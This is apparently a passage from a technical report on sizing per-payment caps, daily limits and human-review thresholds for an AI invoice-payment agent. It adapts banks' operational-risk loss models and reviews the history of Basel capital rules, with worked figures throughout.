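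An expert also reviewed the labels that the rules gave to 300 real coding sessions, and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert worked from a sheet with the suggested labels already filled in, which encourages agreement. The expert said the reason given for a loss made sense in 53.7% of the sessions, and answered "partial" for the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

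The third result is that intervening in selected sessions reduced the largest losses. On 1,000 real coding sessions, the method sent a session for review or isolated it when the expected saving exceeded the cost. The average loss in the worst 5% of sessions (the tail loss) fell by 72%, to $3,069, with intervention in 18.8% of sessions. Using a fixed list of dangerous tools led to intervention in 25.7% of sessions and a higher tail loss of $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers matched the method's tail loss but intervened in 51.3% of sessions. Better pricing alone left the tail loss unchanged, because a premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it.

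The sessions in this test were real, but the dollar losses and the effect of each intervention came from the rules. The comparison also favours the method because it chose when to intervene using the same estimated losses that measured its success. Xu and colleagues varied the severities, review costs and other assumptions in 500 further runs to see how sensitive the comparison was, but these runs cannot reveal an error in the assumptions they all share.

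The method is weakest for payment agents. Only 41 of the 1,000 sessions had the financial profile, and those were also coding sessions. For financial tasks, the method assumes a lognormal severity distribution with a mean of $501,000, partly because faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. That mean is about 170 times the invoice firm's $2,960.

Without settled claims for agents, nobody can check whether sessions that the method prices at $6,000 cost that much on average. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as insurance rates. The invoice firm can still use the rules to decide which of the agent's sessions to examine first, but it must supply its own dollar amounts.

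## Turning the estimates into a spending limit

The firm has estimated a frequency of about 75 errors a year and a severity distribution with a median of $400 and a log standard deviation of 2.0. Its limit applies to the one-in-1,000-year loss, which depends on the whole distribution of total annual losses. Banks calculated that distribution with the loss distribution approach, which combines the frequency and severity distributions. They adopted this method from insurers, whose theory of random claims goes back to 1903.

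Nagaraj and Lee think the approach suits agents better than banks' loan models do, because harmful agent events are rare, severe and "poorly described by a fixed base rate". The first two reasons are good, but the third counts against the simplest version of the approach, which assumes a fixed base rate.

### Simulating the annual loss

Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, compares several ways to do the calculation. The simplest to program is simulation:

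1. Draw the number of errors in one year from the frequency distribution. With a Poisson average of 75, this might be 68 in one simulated year and 81 in the next.
2. Draw a size for each of those errors from the severity distribution.
3. Add the sizes to get the year's total loss.
4. Repeat for at least 100,000 simulated years.
5. Sort the totals from smallest to largest and read off the one that 0.1% of years exceed. With 100,000 years, this is the 99,901st.

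For the invoice agent, the answer is about $2.0 million, eight times what the firm will accept.

The answer varies a little from one run to the next. By Shevchenko's formula, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between the 99,880th and 99,920th totals, here roughly $1.9 million and $2.2 million. Simulating a million years would narrow that range to about 3% either way, but would not correct mistakes in the inputs. Shevchenko assumes the inputs are known, and warns that uncertainty about them can matter a great deal when losses are rare and large.

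The simulation also assumes that errors happen independently and that they are no larger in years that have more of them. Real losses are often not independent. In *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, Bundi (2026) applied the approach to 1,075 losses in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains). In five of seven sectors, the monthly number of losses varied too much for a Poisson distribution, so Bundi used a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the average. The simulation needs the same change for an agent whose errors come in clusters.

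### A formula for the same figure

When losses have a heavy tail, a terrible year is usually an ordinary year plus one enormous loss. Böcker and Klüppelberg (2005), in *Operational VaR*, used this fact to replace the simulation with a short formula, the single-loss approximation. If λ is the expected number of errors, the chance that the year's total exceeds a large amount x is close to λ times the chance that a single error exceeds x. Setting this equal to 0.1% gives

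one-in-1,000-year loss ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ),

where F(x) is the chance that an error costs x or less, and F⁻¹ converts a chance back into an amount. With 75 errors a year, 0.001/75 is one in 75,000, so the firm needs the size that only one error in 75,000 exceeds. For a lognormal distribution with median m and log standard deviation σ, that size is

m × e^(4.2σ) = $400 × e^8.4, or about $1.78 million.

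The 4.2 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds once in 75,000 draws.

This leaves out the year's other errors. *Operational VaR: Meaningful Means* (Böcker and Sprittulla, 2006) refines the formula for severities with a finite average by adding the average cost of those other errors, (λ − 1) times the average loss. Here that adds 74 × $2,960, or $219,000, for a total of $2.0 million, which matches the simulation.

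The correction is worth making. Shevchenko gives a nearly exact answer for a very similar case, with 100 events a year and the same log standard deviation. At a $400 median, that answer is $2.34 million. The single-loss approximation gives $2.03 million, which is 13% too low, and the correction reduces the shortfall to less than 1%.

The single-loss approximation can still fail after it is corrected for the average loss. Degen's *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations* warns against using the approximation naively. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) finds that the correction becomes very inaccurate when the tail is very heavy, because the average loss then grows faster than the figure it is supposed to correct. For the heaviest Pareto tails, the average is infinite, so the correction is infinite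 too. The paper instead uses the average of only those losses below the single-loss figure, which is always finite.

The formula is most useful for showing which inputs determine the result. Böcker and Klüppelberg point out that, at high confidence levels, only the tail of the severity distribution and the average number of events matter. The firm knows less about the tail of the invoice agent's severity distribution than about any other input.

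| Change to the inputs | One-in-1,000-year loss without a cap |
|---|---|
| None | about $2.0 million |
| 194 errors a year instead of 75 | about $3.3 million |
| Log standard deviation of 2.3 instead of 2.0 | about $6.7 million |

The 194 errors are the upper bound from the pilot. The log standard deviation of 2.3 is within two standard errors of the estimate, so it is consistent with the staff's 75 recorded errors. Over the 95% range for the log standard deviation, 1.68 to 2.32, the figure varies from about $0.6 million to $7.3 million. That range is too wide to set a spending limit from, and banks had the same trouble with their own estimates.

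### What a cap does to the tail

Suppose the firm now caps each of the agent's payments at $10,000. In the simulation, it replaces every loss above $10,000 with $10,000 and leaves smaller losses unchanged. The one-in-1,000-year loss falls from $2.0 million to about $210,000. The table shows the same calculation for other caps and for the wider spread, all with 75 errors a year. Capped figures are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

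| Per-action cap | Log standard deviation 2.0 | Log standard deviation 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | $6.7 million |
| $50,000 | $405,000 | $545,000 |
| $10,000 | $210,000 | $245,000 |
| $3,000 | $115,000 | $120,000 |

The wider spread more than triples the loss without a cap, but adds about 16% with a $10,000 cap and about 6% with a $3,000 cap. About four of the 75 errors a year would exceed $10,000, and the wider spread raises that number to six. With a cap at that level, the firm only has to know how many such errors there are, whereas without one it also has to know how large they could be, which it cannot learn from its records.

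Bundi similarly caps each simulated loss at the largest amount that any one protocol in the sector holds, because a single event cannot cause a larger loss. The cap matters most when the fitted tail is so heavy that the average loss would otherwise be infinite. The $2 million daily limit on the invoice agent's bank login is already a cap of this kind. That limit alone would reduce the $6.7 million figure to less than $3 million, but the firm needs a much lower limit.

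Counting a larger error as a $10,000 loss is cautious, because the system would hold the payment as a draft and a careful approver might well catch the mistake. If approvers caught every such error, the one-in-1,000-year loss would be about $140,000. But an agent can respond to a refused payment by sending a smaller wrong one, and the firm has no data on how often that would happen.

All of these figures depend on the loss being no larger than the payment. That is true of a duplicate or a misread amount, but not of fines or changed bank details, which need the separate rules the firm has already set.

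The figures also cover only what the agent does alone. Suppose approvers miss one in five of the wrong payments above $10,000, whatever their size. The one-in-1,000-year loss for the agent and approvers together would then be about $940,000, because the cap does not limit the payments that approvers miss. A cap moves the largest risks to the approvers, so the firm should keep the second approval it already requires above $25,000.

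A per-action cap also cannot prevent a day of misdirected actions, which alone would exceed the firm's risk appetite. The firm therefore needs a daily limit too.

### Solving for the cap

So far the firm has chosen a cap and calculated the loss. To set the limit, it repeats the simulation with different caps until the one-in-1,000-year loss equals its $250,000 risk appetite. At 75 errors a year, that cap is just under $15,000.

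This calculation uses the best estimate of the error rate, which is based on only three errors. The next table gives the largest cap that keeps the loss within $250,000 at other error rates. Those rates are the confidence bounds calculated earlier for the pilot and for two longer pilots that the firm might run.

| Errors a year | Where the figure comes from | Largest cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lower bound, 3 errors in 2,000 payments | more than $50,000 |
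| 75 | Best estimate | $14,600 |
| 102 | Upper bound, 30 errors in 20,000 payments | $8,700 |
| 148 | Upper bound, 6 errors in 4,000 payments | $4,700 |
| 194 | Upper bound, 3 errors in 2,000 payments | $3,000 |

The pilot is therefore consistent with caps from $3,000 to more than $50,000. Uncertainty about the spread of error sizes matters less. With 75 errors a year and a log standard deviation of 2.3, the cap would be about $10,400. Once there is a cap, the firm learns more from counting errors than from studying their sizes, and counting is also easier.

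The firm should use the upper bound. If it set a $15,000 cap and the true rate were 194 errors a year, the agent would lose about $346,000 in an average year, so the firm would exceed its one-in-1,000-year limit almost every year. Setting a $3,000 cap when the true rate is 75 would do much less harm, because people would review some payments that the agent could have made safely.

A cap also makes the largest annual losses more sensitive to clusters of errors. Böcker and Klüppelberg found that clusters of events have almost no effect on these losses, because one huge loss dominates the year anyway. Without a cap, this is true of the agent. If its 75 errors came in groups of 25 on three bad days a year, the one-in-1,000-year loss would rise only from $2.0 million to about $2.1 million. With a $10,000 cap, no single loss can dominate, and the same clustering raises the figure from $210,000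 to about $400,000. The caps in the table are therefore too high for an agent whose errors cluster.

Chen examines the same trade-off starting from the reserve, using a curve called the authority frontier to show how much an agent may do with a given amount. In Chen's four test environments, the agent could do almost nothing with a small reserve, and more as the reserve grew. The required reserve varied by a factor of 22 between environments and was larger where the most serious actions were harder to reverse. A firm therefore can't copy a cap from an agent that does different work, even if both agents run on the same model.

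A single large payment can also get under the cap in pieces. Chen proves that splitting doesn't help when the charge for each payment depends on the running total. If E is the exposure so far and Φ(E) the total charge for it, a payment that adds ΔE costs

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E).

These differences add up to the same amount however the agent divides the payment. The proof covers only payments within one boundary, such as one company, one type of payment and one period, so it would not hold if the agent could also use a second account outside that boundary. The invoice firm can use a simpler version of this idea by applying its cap to the total each supplier receives in a day.

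### When a review is worth its cost

The cap calculated from the loss limit does not include the cost of human review. Xu and colleagues account for this cost in the rule they used to select coding sessions, which is to intervene when the expected saving covers the cost. They prove that this rule minimizes total expected cost. The algebra is trivial, as they admit, but the saving and the cost are hard to estimate.

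Suppose a review takes eight minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, so it costs $8. The agent gets 0.15% of payments wrong, and a wrong payment is lost completely. Reviewing a payment of x dollars then avoids an expected loss of 0.0015x, which equals $8 when x is about $5,300. On average, the firm does best by reviewing payments above that amount and accepting the occasional loss on smaller ones.

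*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, describes the standard form of this rule, which dates back to the 1970s. A person should review an output when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. With a 30% chance of a fault, a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of that loss but not if it costs 40%.

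This rule gives a different threshold for each type of invoice. In the earlier example, the agent got 2% of foreign-currency invoices wrong. Reviewing one of these is worth the cost if the invoice is for $400 or more, so the firm should check most of them. A single threshold for all invoices would send too many safe payments to reviewers and too few risky ones.

The $5,300 is sensitive to each input:

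| Change | Break-even payment |
|---|---|
| None | $5,300 |
| Reviewers catch only 80% of errors | $6,700 |
| The firm recovers half of each wrong payment | $10,700 |
| The error rate is at the pilot's upper bound, 0.39% | $2,100 |
| A review costs $220 | $147,000 |

The $220 is Xu and colleagues' default for a customer running financial operations, based on compliance staff wages plus overhead. Their default for a customer who only looks things up is $20. A routine invoice check is quicker than a compliance review, so $8 is plausible, but the firm should time its own reviewers before relying on that figure.

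It should also measure what the reviewers achieve. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The third is easy to forget, but a reviewer who introduces one error for every five caught reduces the number of errors by only four-fifths as much as the catch rate suggests.

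Reviewing very small payments individually costs more than it saves. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, uses payment data with a median payment of $0.007. At $1 a review, checking a payment of that size costs 143 times what it is worth. Running the full detection system on the test payments cost $138, including $123 for review, and protected $18. The break-even point was a median payment of about five cents. Below that level, it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, rather than review each payment.

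The break-even rule treats each payment separately, although one unreviewed mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh),

where c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread through later unreviewed work. The formula applies when h is below c and the result is between 0 and 1. If the harm is a third of the review cost, the example in the book gives 0.78, which implies a β of about 1.3. People would then review about a fifth of the actions, although without any spreading they would review none.

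Nobody has measured β for an invoice agent. The formula also assumes that all actions are equally harmful, so it gives the share of payments to review but not which ones. It still supports reviewing a few payments below the break-even, especially an agent's first payment to a new supplier, which the agent may later use as a precedent.

### When the two limits differ

The firm now has a cap of $3,000 from its loss limit and a break-even of $5,300 from its review costs. It should use the lower figure, and the reason depends on which figure is lower.

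If the break-even is lower, the firm saves money by reviewing payments that it could safely leave to the agent, and it uses only part of its loss appetite. With 75 errors a year and a $5,300 cap, the one-in-1,000-year loss is about $155,000. The department can give the unused $95,000 to another agent or keep it for events such as the misdirected day.

If the loss limit gives a lower cap than the break-even rule, as it does here, some reviews cost more than they save on average. The firm pays for them because it has promised to keep losses in bad years within $250,000, and the break-even rule is based only on the average. If that cost is too high, the firm can gather more evidence about the error rate, make reviews cheaper, or ask the people who set the risk appetite to raise it, but the accounts payable manager should not just use the break-even cap instead.

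The lower cap costs the firm little in this example. Suppose half of the firm's invoices are below $700 and their sizes follow a lognormal distribution. About 12% of invoices then exceed $3,000, and 5% exceed $5,300. The lower cap sends about 3,500 more invoices a year to reviewers, at a cost of roughly $28,000. At the pilot's error rate, those reviews would prevent about $20,000 of losses, for a net cost of about $7,000 or $8,000 a year. If the true rate were 194 errors a year, the same reviews would prevent about $53,000 of losses, for a net saving of $25,000.

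Reviewers' time sets a further limit. A $3,000 cap produces about 24 reviews on an average day, or a little over three hours of work, but three times that volume at month-end would take almost ten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. If the queue exceeds that load, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Raising the cap to clear the queue would give the agent more authority without any evidence that it had become more reliable.

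The firm therefore starts the agent at $3,000. It can raise the cap to $5,300 once the upper bound on errors falls below about 136 a year. That would happen, for example, if reviewers found 8 errors in the first 5,400 payments, which take 27 working days at normal volume. Even if later evidence supported a $15,000 cap, the firm would have no reason to use it while a review costs $8, because reviewing a payment above $5,300 saves more than it costs.

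## Why banks' loss models failed and which failures carry over to agents

The firm calculated its $3,000 cap with the loss distribution approach, which the Basel Committee no longer accepts for setting banks' capital. Banks had used it for about ten years to estimate their one-in-1,000-year operational losses, and the estimates were unstable, hard to compare and easy to influence. A payment agent with a cap avoids some of these problems, but other conditions are worse for agents than they were for banks.

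### What Basel II asked banks to estimate

Basel II, the capital rules of 2004, gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk, which Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) describe in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. The simplest set capital at 15% of a bank's average gross income, and another used between 12% and 18% depending on the line of business. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank used its own model.

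A bank using the AMA sorted its losses into 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven event types. Most banks then applied the loss distribution approach to these cells. The capital requirement was the one-in-1,000-year loss, less any expected loss the bank had already provided for.

The model had to use four kinds of information. A bank's own losses showed what usually went wrong, while other banks' losses and scenarios worked out by staff covered large events the bank had never suffered. Factors such as audit findings let the bank adjust for the current state of its controls. Basel II let each bank decide how to weight the four kinds, so two banks with the same losses could end up with very different capital requirements.

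### What the loss data could not support

Banks' losses had extremely heavy tails. In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli (2004) fitted a tail distribution to each of eight business lines, using more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee for 2001. Each fit gives a parameter ξ, equal to 1/α in the Pareto formula, so the average loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Six of the eight lines had a ξ above 1. The estimates ranged from 0.85 for asset management to 1.39 for commercial banking. Payment and settlement, the line closest to the invoice agent's work, had a ξ of 1.23.

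*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) shows how such tails affect capital calculations. A single loss can exceed all the others combined, and pooling two risks can require more capital than the two need separately. If ξ is 1.25, for example, two identical and independent risks have a combined one-in-1,000-year loss about 2.4 times that of either one. Adding up departments' separate limits, which is usually cautious, would then give too low a total.

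They also warned that infinite averages can result from mixing losses of different kinds, because a few losses from a very heavy-tailed source can determine the fit for the whole sample. Moscadelli pooled losses from 89 banks, so his figures may overstate how heavy the tail is at any one of them. A bank could not check this from its own records because they contained too few large losses.

Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009) examined this shortage in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* and concluded that a 99.9% estimate forces a bank to extrapolate far beyond any loss it has recorded. For the invoice firm, the uncapped one-in-1,000-year loss depends mainly on the error size that only one error in 75,000 exceeds. Even if the firm knew that error sizes followed a lognormal distribution, it would need about 16,600 recorded errors to estimate that size to within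 10%. At 75 errors a year, collecting them would take about 220 years.

Small samples also make capital estimates too high on average, as Opdyke (2014) showed in *Estimating operational risk capital with greater accuracy, precision, and robustness*. Overestimating the spread of losses raises the capital figure by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so the errors don't cancel out even when the estimates of the spread are right on average. With samples of 75 errors like the invoice firm's, the estimate of the one-in-75,000 error would be about 30% too high on average, although roughly half of the samples would give a figure that was too low.

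*Bank capital for operational risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) called the resulting models fragile because small changes in the data had dramatic effects on the capital figure. In a bank simulated by Peters and colleagues, for example, raising the log standard deviation of rare large losses from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the average annual loss from €15 million to €21 million, but increased the one-in-1,000-year loss from €260 million to €772 million. The invoice firm would have the same problem without a cap. Adding one $500,000 loss to the staff's 75 recorded errors would raise the estimate from $2.0 million to about $3.9 million.

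### Favourable models and late losses

A bank could also choose among models that fitted its data about equally well. Suppose the invoice firm kept its lognormal distribution for the smallest 95% of errors but gave the largest 5% a Pareto tail with α = 1.1. Without a cap or a bank limit, its one-in-1,000-year loss would be roughly $20 million instead of $2.0 million. Capital costs a bank money, so the bank has a reason to prefer the model with the lower figure.

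This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to the Federal Reserve, argues that any bank allowed to model its own capital requirement will judge its modelling choices partly by their effect on that requirement. The group promotes its own system of risk indicators, but the argument does not depend on that system. The letter adds that traders' models are tested every day by market prices, while the events that operational risk models are supposed to predict may not occur for decades.

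A bad model can go unnoticed even with daily prices. In 2012, JPMorgan's model for one portfolio of credit derivatives showed about half the true risk for several months (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026, *How to spot outliers*). The bank's existing controls missed the error, and losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

Legal losses caused a further problem because they can arrive years after the conduct that led to them. In August 2014, the US Justice Department announced a $16.65 billion settlement with Bank of America, largely over mortgage securities sold before or during the 2008 crisis. A loss database from 2008 would not have included it. Once a bank records such a settlement, its model raises its capital requirement for a business it may have closed long before. Peters and colleagues note that the distribution of losses from the same list of incidents can change over time as court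 cases change the amounts.

### From models to a formula

By 2015, bankers and regulators largely agreed that the AMA was not working. *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling* quotes Bill Coen, the committee's secretary general, as saying that views on the AMA "largely converge". The simpler methods had failed too. They based capital requirements on income, so the requirements stayed flat or fell during and after the financial crisis, while operational losses became larger and more frequent.

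In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016), the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) because its complexity and the wide range of banks' modelling practices had made capital requirements hard to compare and "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. The committee was therefore concerned with consistency between banks as well as accuracy. A firm that sets limits for its own agents doesn't have to match other firms, but it does need to use the same method in all its departments.

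In December 2017 the committee adopted the standardised approach, which replaced all the earlier methods with one formula. It starts with the business indicator (BI), a measure of a bank's volume of business. The indicator adds up income from interest, leases and dividends, income or expenses from services, and gains or losses from trading and other financial activities, all averaged over three years. The formula then applies rates that rise with size, like tax brackets:

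| Part of the business indicator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 billion | 12% |
| €1 billion to €30 billion | 15% |
| Above €30 billion | 18% |

The result is the business indicator component (BIC). In the Basel Committee's example, a bank with a business indicator of €35 billion has a BIC of €5.37 billion.

The formula multiplies this by the internal loss multiplier (ILM), which reflects the bank's past losses:

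capital = BIC × ILM, where ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8).

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years. The multiplier is 1 when LC equals BIC, which for the bank in the example means losses averaging €358 million a year.

| Average annual loss | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €358 million | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
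| €716 million | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |
| €3.58 billion | 2.08 | €11.2 billion |

Because of the logarithm, the capital requirement grows more slowly than losses. A bank whose losses double needs 24% more capital, and one whose losses rise tenfold needs about twice as much. National regulators may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes past losses from the calculation.

### Objections to the formula

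Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the AMA and standardise how banks used it. They tested the 2016 draft on simulated banks whose business volume and true risk never changed. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, ten of them from a heavy-tailed distribution. Over 1,000 simulated years, a bank's capital requirement could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. With the heaviest tails, it sometimes reached three or four times its long-run average.

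The final formula is less sensitive to large losses than the draft. The draft counted losses above €100 million 19 times and losses below €10 million 7 times, while the final version counts every loss 15 times and reduces the effect further through an exponent of 0.8. But a single €5 billion loss would still raise the example bank's capital from €5.4 billion to about €7.1 billion. It would stay there for ten years, until the loss left the calculation, whether or not the bank had fixed the cause.

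Peters and colleagues also called the draft "the most formidable disincentive to report losses". A bank could ignore a loss, divide it into smaller ones or record it under another type of risk. Its staff also had to decide when a pending lawsuit was certain enough to count, with only vague guidance from the draft. The formula therefore gave banks the opportunity to manipulate their loss records instead of their models.

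The proposed formula also relied on modelling. Peters and colleagues trace it to an earlier draft, for which the Basel Committee fitted four severity distributions to many banks' losses, estimated each bank's 99.9% loss with the single-loss approximation, and looked for accounting figures that predicted those estimates. Replacing the banks' individual models with a shared one made their requirements comparable but did not improve the underlying data.

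*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) makes the best case for keeping internal models. It concedes that the AMA had serious problems, but argues that a model can at least lower a bank's capital requirement when the bank improves its controls. A formula based on volume and old losses doesn't reflect that improvement, and so penalises good banks relative to bad ones. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on supervisors being able to tell real improvements from convenient modelling assumptions, which they had found very hard.

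### Whether past losses predict future ones

Regulators also disagree about whether a loss history should affect capital. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) decided to ignore it, for reasons summarised in ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Rare, severe events differ so much that one is a poor guide to the next. Old losses also become less informative as a bank's business changes, but the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year.

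Curti and Migueis, at the Federal Reserve, are more favourable about loss data in *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023). According to the Risk Accounting Standards Board's summary, they find that past losses help to predict future ones even after controlling for a wide range of financial characteristics. They suggest that losses reflect things outsiders can't easily see, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk. They also find that the number of past losses generally predicts better than their size, probably because the number is more stable.

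The two positions are compatible. A bank that makes many mistakes this year will probably make many next year, but its largest loss this year is a poor predictor of next year's. This also supports basing an agent's limit mainly on how many errors it makes.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The largest American banks still calculate operational risk capital with their own models. In March 2026, the federal agencies proposed to replace these models with a requirement based on business volume, with reductions for lower-risk activities such as investment management (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) explains that the agencies also dropped the loss multiplier from their 2023 proposal. That multiplier could never fall below 1, so past losses could only have raised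 a bank's capital requirement.

For the nine holding companies affected, the agencies estimate that risk-weighted assets for operational risk, which are used to calculate required capital, are $1,745 billion under the present models and would be $927 billion under the formula. That comparison overstates the relief, because other rules currently determine how much capital most of these banks must hold. Measured against the requirements that now determine their capital, and including the effects of two related proposals, capital for operational risk would rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

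The rule is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a vote by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal did not include an effective date.

The European Union has applied the standardised approach since January 2025, and Britain will follow in January 2027. ORX lists both, along with Australia, as leaving out past losses, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore include them. The requirement therefore depends, or will soon depend, on volume alone in three of the largest banking jurisdictions.

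Banks may still model their operational losses for their own purposes. Regulators objected to using the results to set minimum capital. An agent's limit is set internally, but the objection still partly applies, because the department that wants a higher limit may also supply the estimates.

### Heavy tails and the 99.9% target with a cap

The cap is the main difference between a payment agent and a bank, because the average loss cannot be infinite if no loss can exceed $10,000. The table shows three tests of the invoice agent's one-in-1,000-year loss, repeated with and without a $10,000 cap.

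| Change | No cap | $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | $210,000 |
| One extra $500,000 loss in the staff's records | $3.9 million | $240,000 |
| A Pareto tail for the largest 5% of errors | about $20 million | $210,000 |
| A one-in-20-year loss instead | about $0.5 million | $165,000 |

With the cap, the choice of tail has no effect, because the two distributions differ only above $10,700, where every loss counts as $10,000. The upward bias that Opdyke found also nearly disappears, because overestimating the log standard deviation now raises the loss by about as much as underestimating it lowers the loss. Log standard deviations of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 give losses of about $175,000, $210,000 and $245,000.

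The last row concerns the 99.9% target. Without a cap, the loss exceeded in one year in 1,000 is roughly four times the loss exceeded in one year in 20, and almost all the increase comes from errors larger than any in the records. With a cap, the increase is less than 30%, so a firm that has checked its one-in-20-year figure against experience has some reason to trust its one-in-1,000-year figure.

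This reassurance does not extend to events outside the cap's control, such as a misdirected day. The firm's 99.9% figure for these events still depends on judgment, as a bank's did. The firm should report that part of the estimate separately instead of adding it to a total that looks precise.

### A short history that the firm can partly replace

An agent's record may cover only a few weeks, while banks had years of losses. But a firm can run last year's 50,000 invoices through its agent before the agent pays anything, whereas a bank could not rerun 2008 with different controls. If the firm found 75 errors, the 95% upper bound would fall from the pilot's 194 errors a year to about 91, which is low enough to justify the $5,300 break-even cap.

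A test on old invoices misses the same kinds of problems as shadow running. But a firm can repeat the test thousands of times, which is its largest advantage over a bank. Repeating the test also lets the firm change one thing, such as the prompt, and see whether the number of errors changes.

The agent's complete logs also help. Most wrong payments come to light within weeks or at the year-end audit, so the firm doesn't face the long delays of mortgage litigation. The firm would face such delays with an agent that screened job applicants or advised customers, because a claim could arrive years after the firm retired it.

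### Systems that change and attackers who adapt

System changes are a much bigger problem for agents than for banks. The PRA worried that a bank's loss data become less useful over ten years, but a new model version can make an agent's record out of date overnight. Suppose the invoice firm discarded its evidence after every update and returned to the $3,000 cap. At the pilot's error rate, it would need about 27 working days of checked payments to justify a $5,300 cap. The agent would spend more than 40% of the year at the lower cap if updates were quarterly, and would never reach the higher one if they were monthly.

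A faulty update can also do its damage before anyone has measured the losses. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki note that Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss built up in 45 minutes. No method of estimating annual losses works that fast, so the cap has to be in place before the update is deployed.

Fraudsters make past loss frequency a poor guide to future losses at banks too, but agents give them a more uniform target. A second clerk may question a forged document that fooled the first, but a document that fools an agent will probably fool every copy of that agent until someone changes the system. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock whose timing nobody controls, but argue that a deliberate attack turns "every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice".

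Suppose a dishonest supplier on the approved list found that the agent accepted invoices for work nobody had ordered. The supplier could submit one $2,900 invoice each working day, stay below the cap, and collect $725,000 in a year, almost three times the firm's loss limit. A limit on the total paid to each supplier would reduce this loss, but a better estimate of the agent's ordinary error rate would not.

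### Gaming the count instead of the tail

A cap removes most of the benefit of choosing a convenient tail, so a department that wants a higher cap has more to gain by reducing the number of errors counted. Suppose the accounts payable manager persuaded the reviewers that one of the pilot's three errors was the supplier's fault. The upper bound would fall from 194 errors a year to 157, and the largest cap consistent with the $250,000 limit would rise by 40%, from $3,000 to about $4,200.

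All the methods of manipulation that Peters and colleagues expected banks to use would work here. A department could leave an error out, record it as a supplier dispute, treat several errors as one, or choose easy invoices for the test. Complete logs make these tricks easier to detect because someone outside the department can sample the payments and classify them again. Few outsiders could have repeated the judgments in a bank's AMA model so easily. But the logs deter manipulation only if someone does this second check, and the manager should not know in advance which payments it will cover.

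### A volume formula as a fallback

Firms that have no usable error data, or do not trust the department that collected it, could follow the regulators and use a formula based on volume. But the Basel formula would not work as a limit, because it produces an amount of capital that grows with the business. A firm that copied it and let each agent spend a fixed percentage of its normal volume would give its busiest agents the most authority. For the same acceptable loss, the cap on each payment should get smaller as the number of payments grows.

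A simple formula with this property is

cap = A / K,

where A is the acceptable annual loss and K is the number of errors that the agent has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. The firm gets K from the number of payments and an assumed error rate. If no error can cost more than the cap, K errors cannot cost more than A, however the sizes of the errors are distributed. The firm therefore needs no severity distribution.

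With A at $250,000, the formula gives the following caps for the invoice agent.

| Payments a year | Assumed error rate | K | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.39%, the pilot's upper bound | 239 | about $1,050 |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | about 450 | about $560 |
| 50,000 | 1%, a default for an untested agent | about 570 | about $440 |

The 1% default is invented. A firm would set its own default, preferably from the worst error rate among the agents it has tested, and could set a higher rate for agents with riskier tools.

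The simple formula gives a cap of $1,050, while the full calculation allowed $3,000 at the same assumed error rate. The lower cap would send about 12,600 more invoices a year to reviewers, at a cost of roughly $100,000 before counting the errors they catch. The full calculation therefore probably pays for itself for the invoice agent, but for a small agent the extra review may cost less than building and defending a loss model.

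The formula also has the weakness that bank staff saw in the Basel version. A careful agent and a careless one receive the same cap if they make the same number of payments. The firm can correct this by replacing the assumed error rate with a measured one, but it should not copy the Basel loss multiplier. That multiplier responds slowly because a bank's total loss depends heavily on a few extreme events. An error count is steadier, so the agent's cap should fall by about half when the measured error rate doubles.

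K is valid only if errors are independent. If they cluster, the firm has to estimate the number and size of the clusters, and the formula is much less simple.

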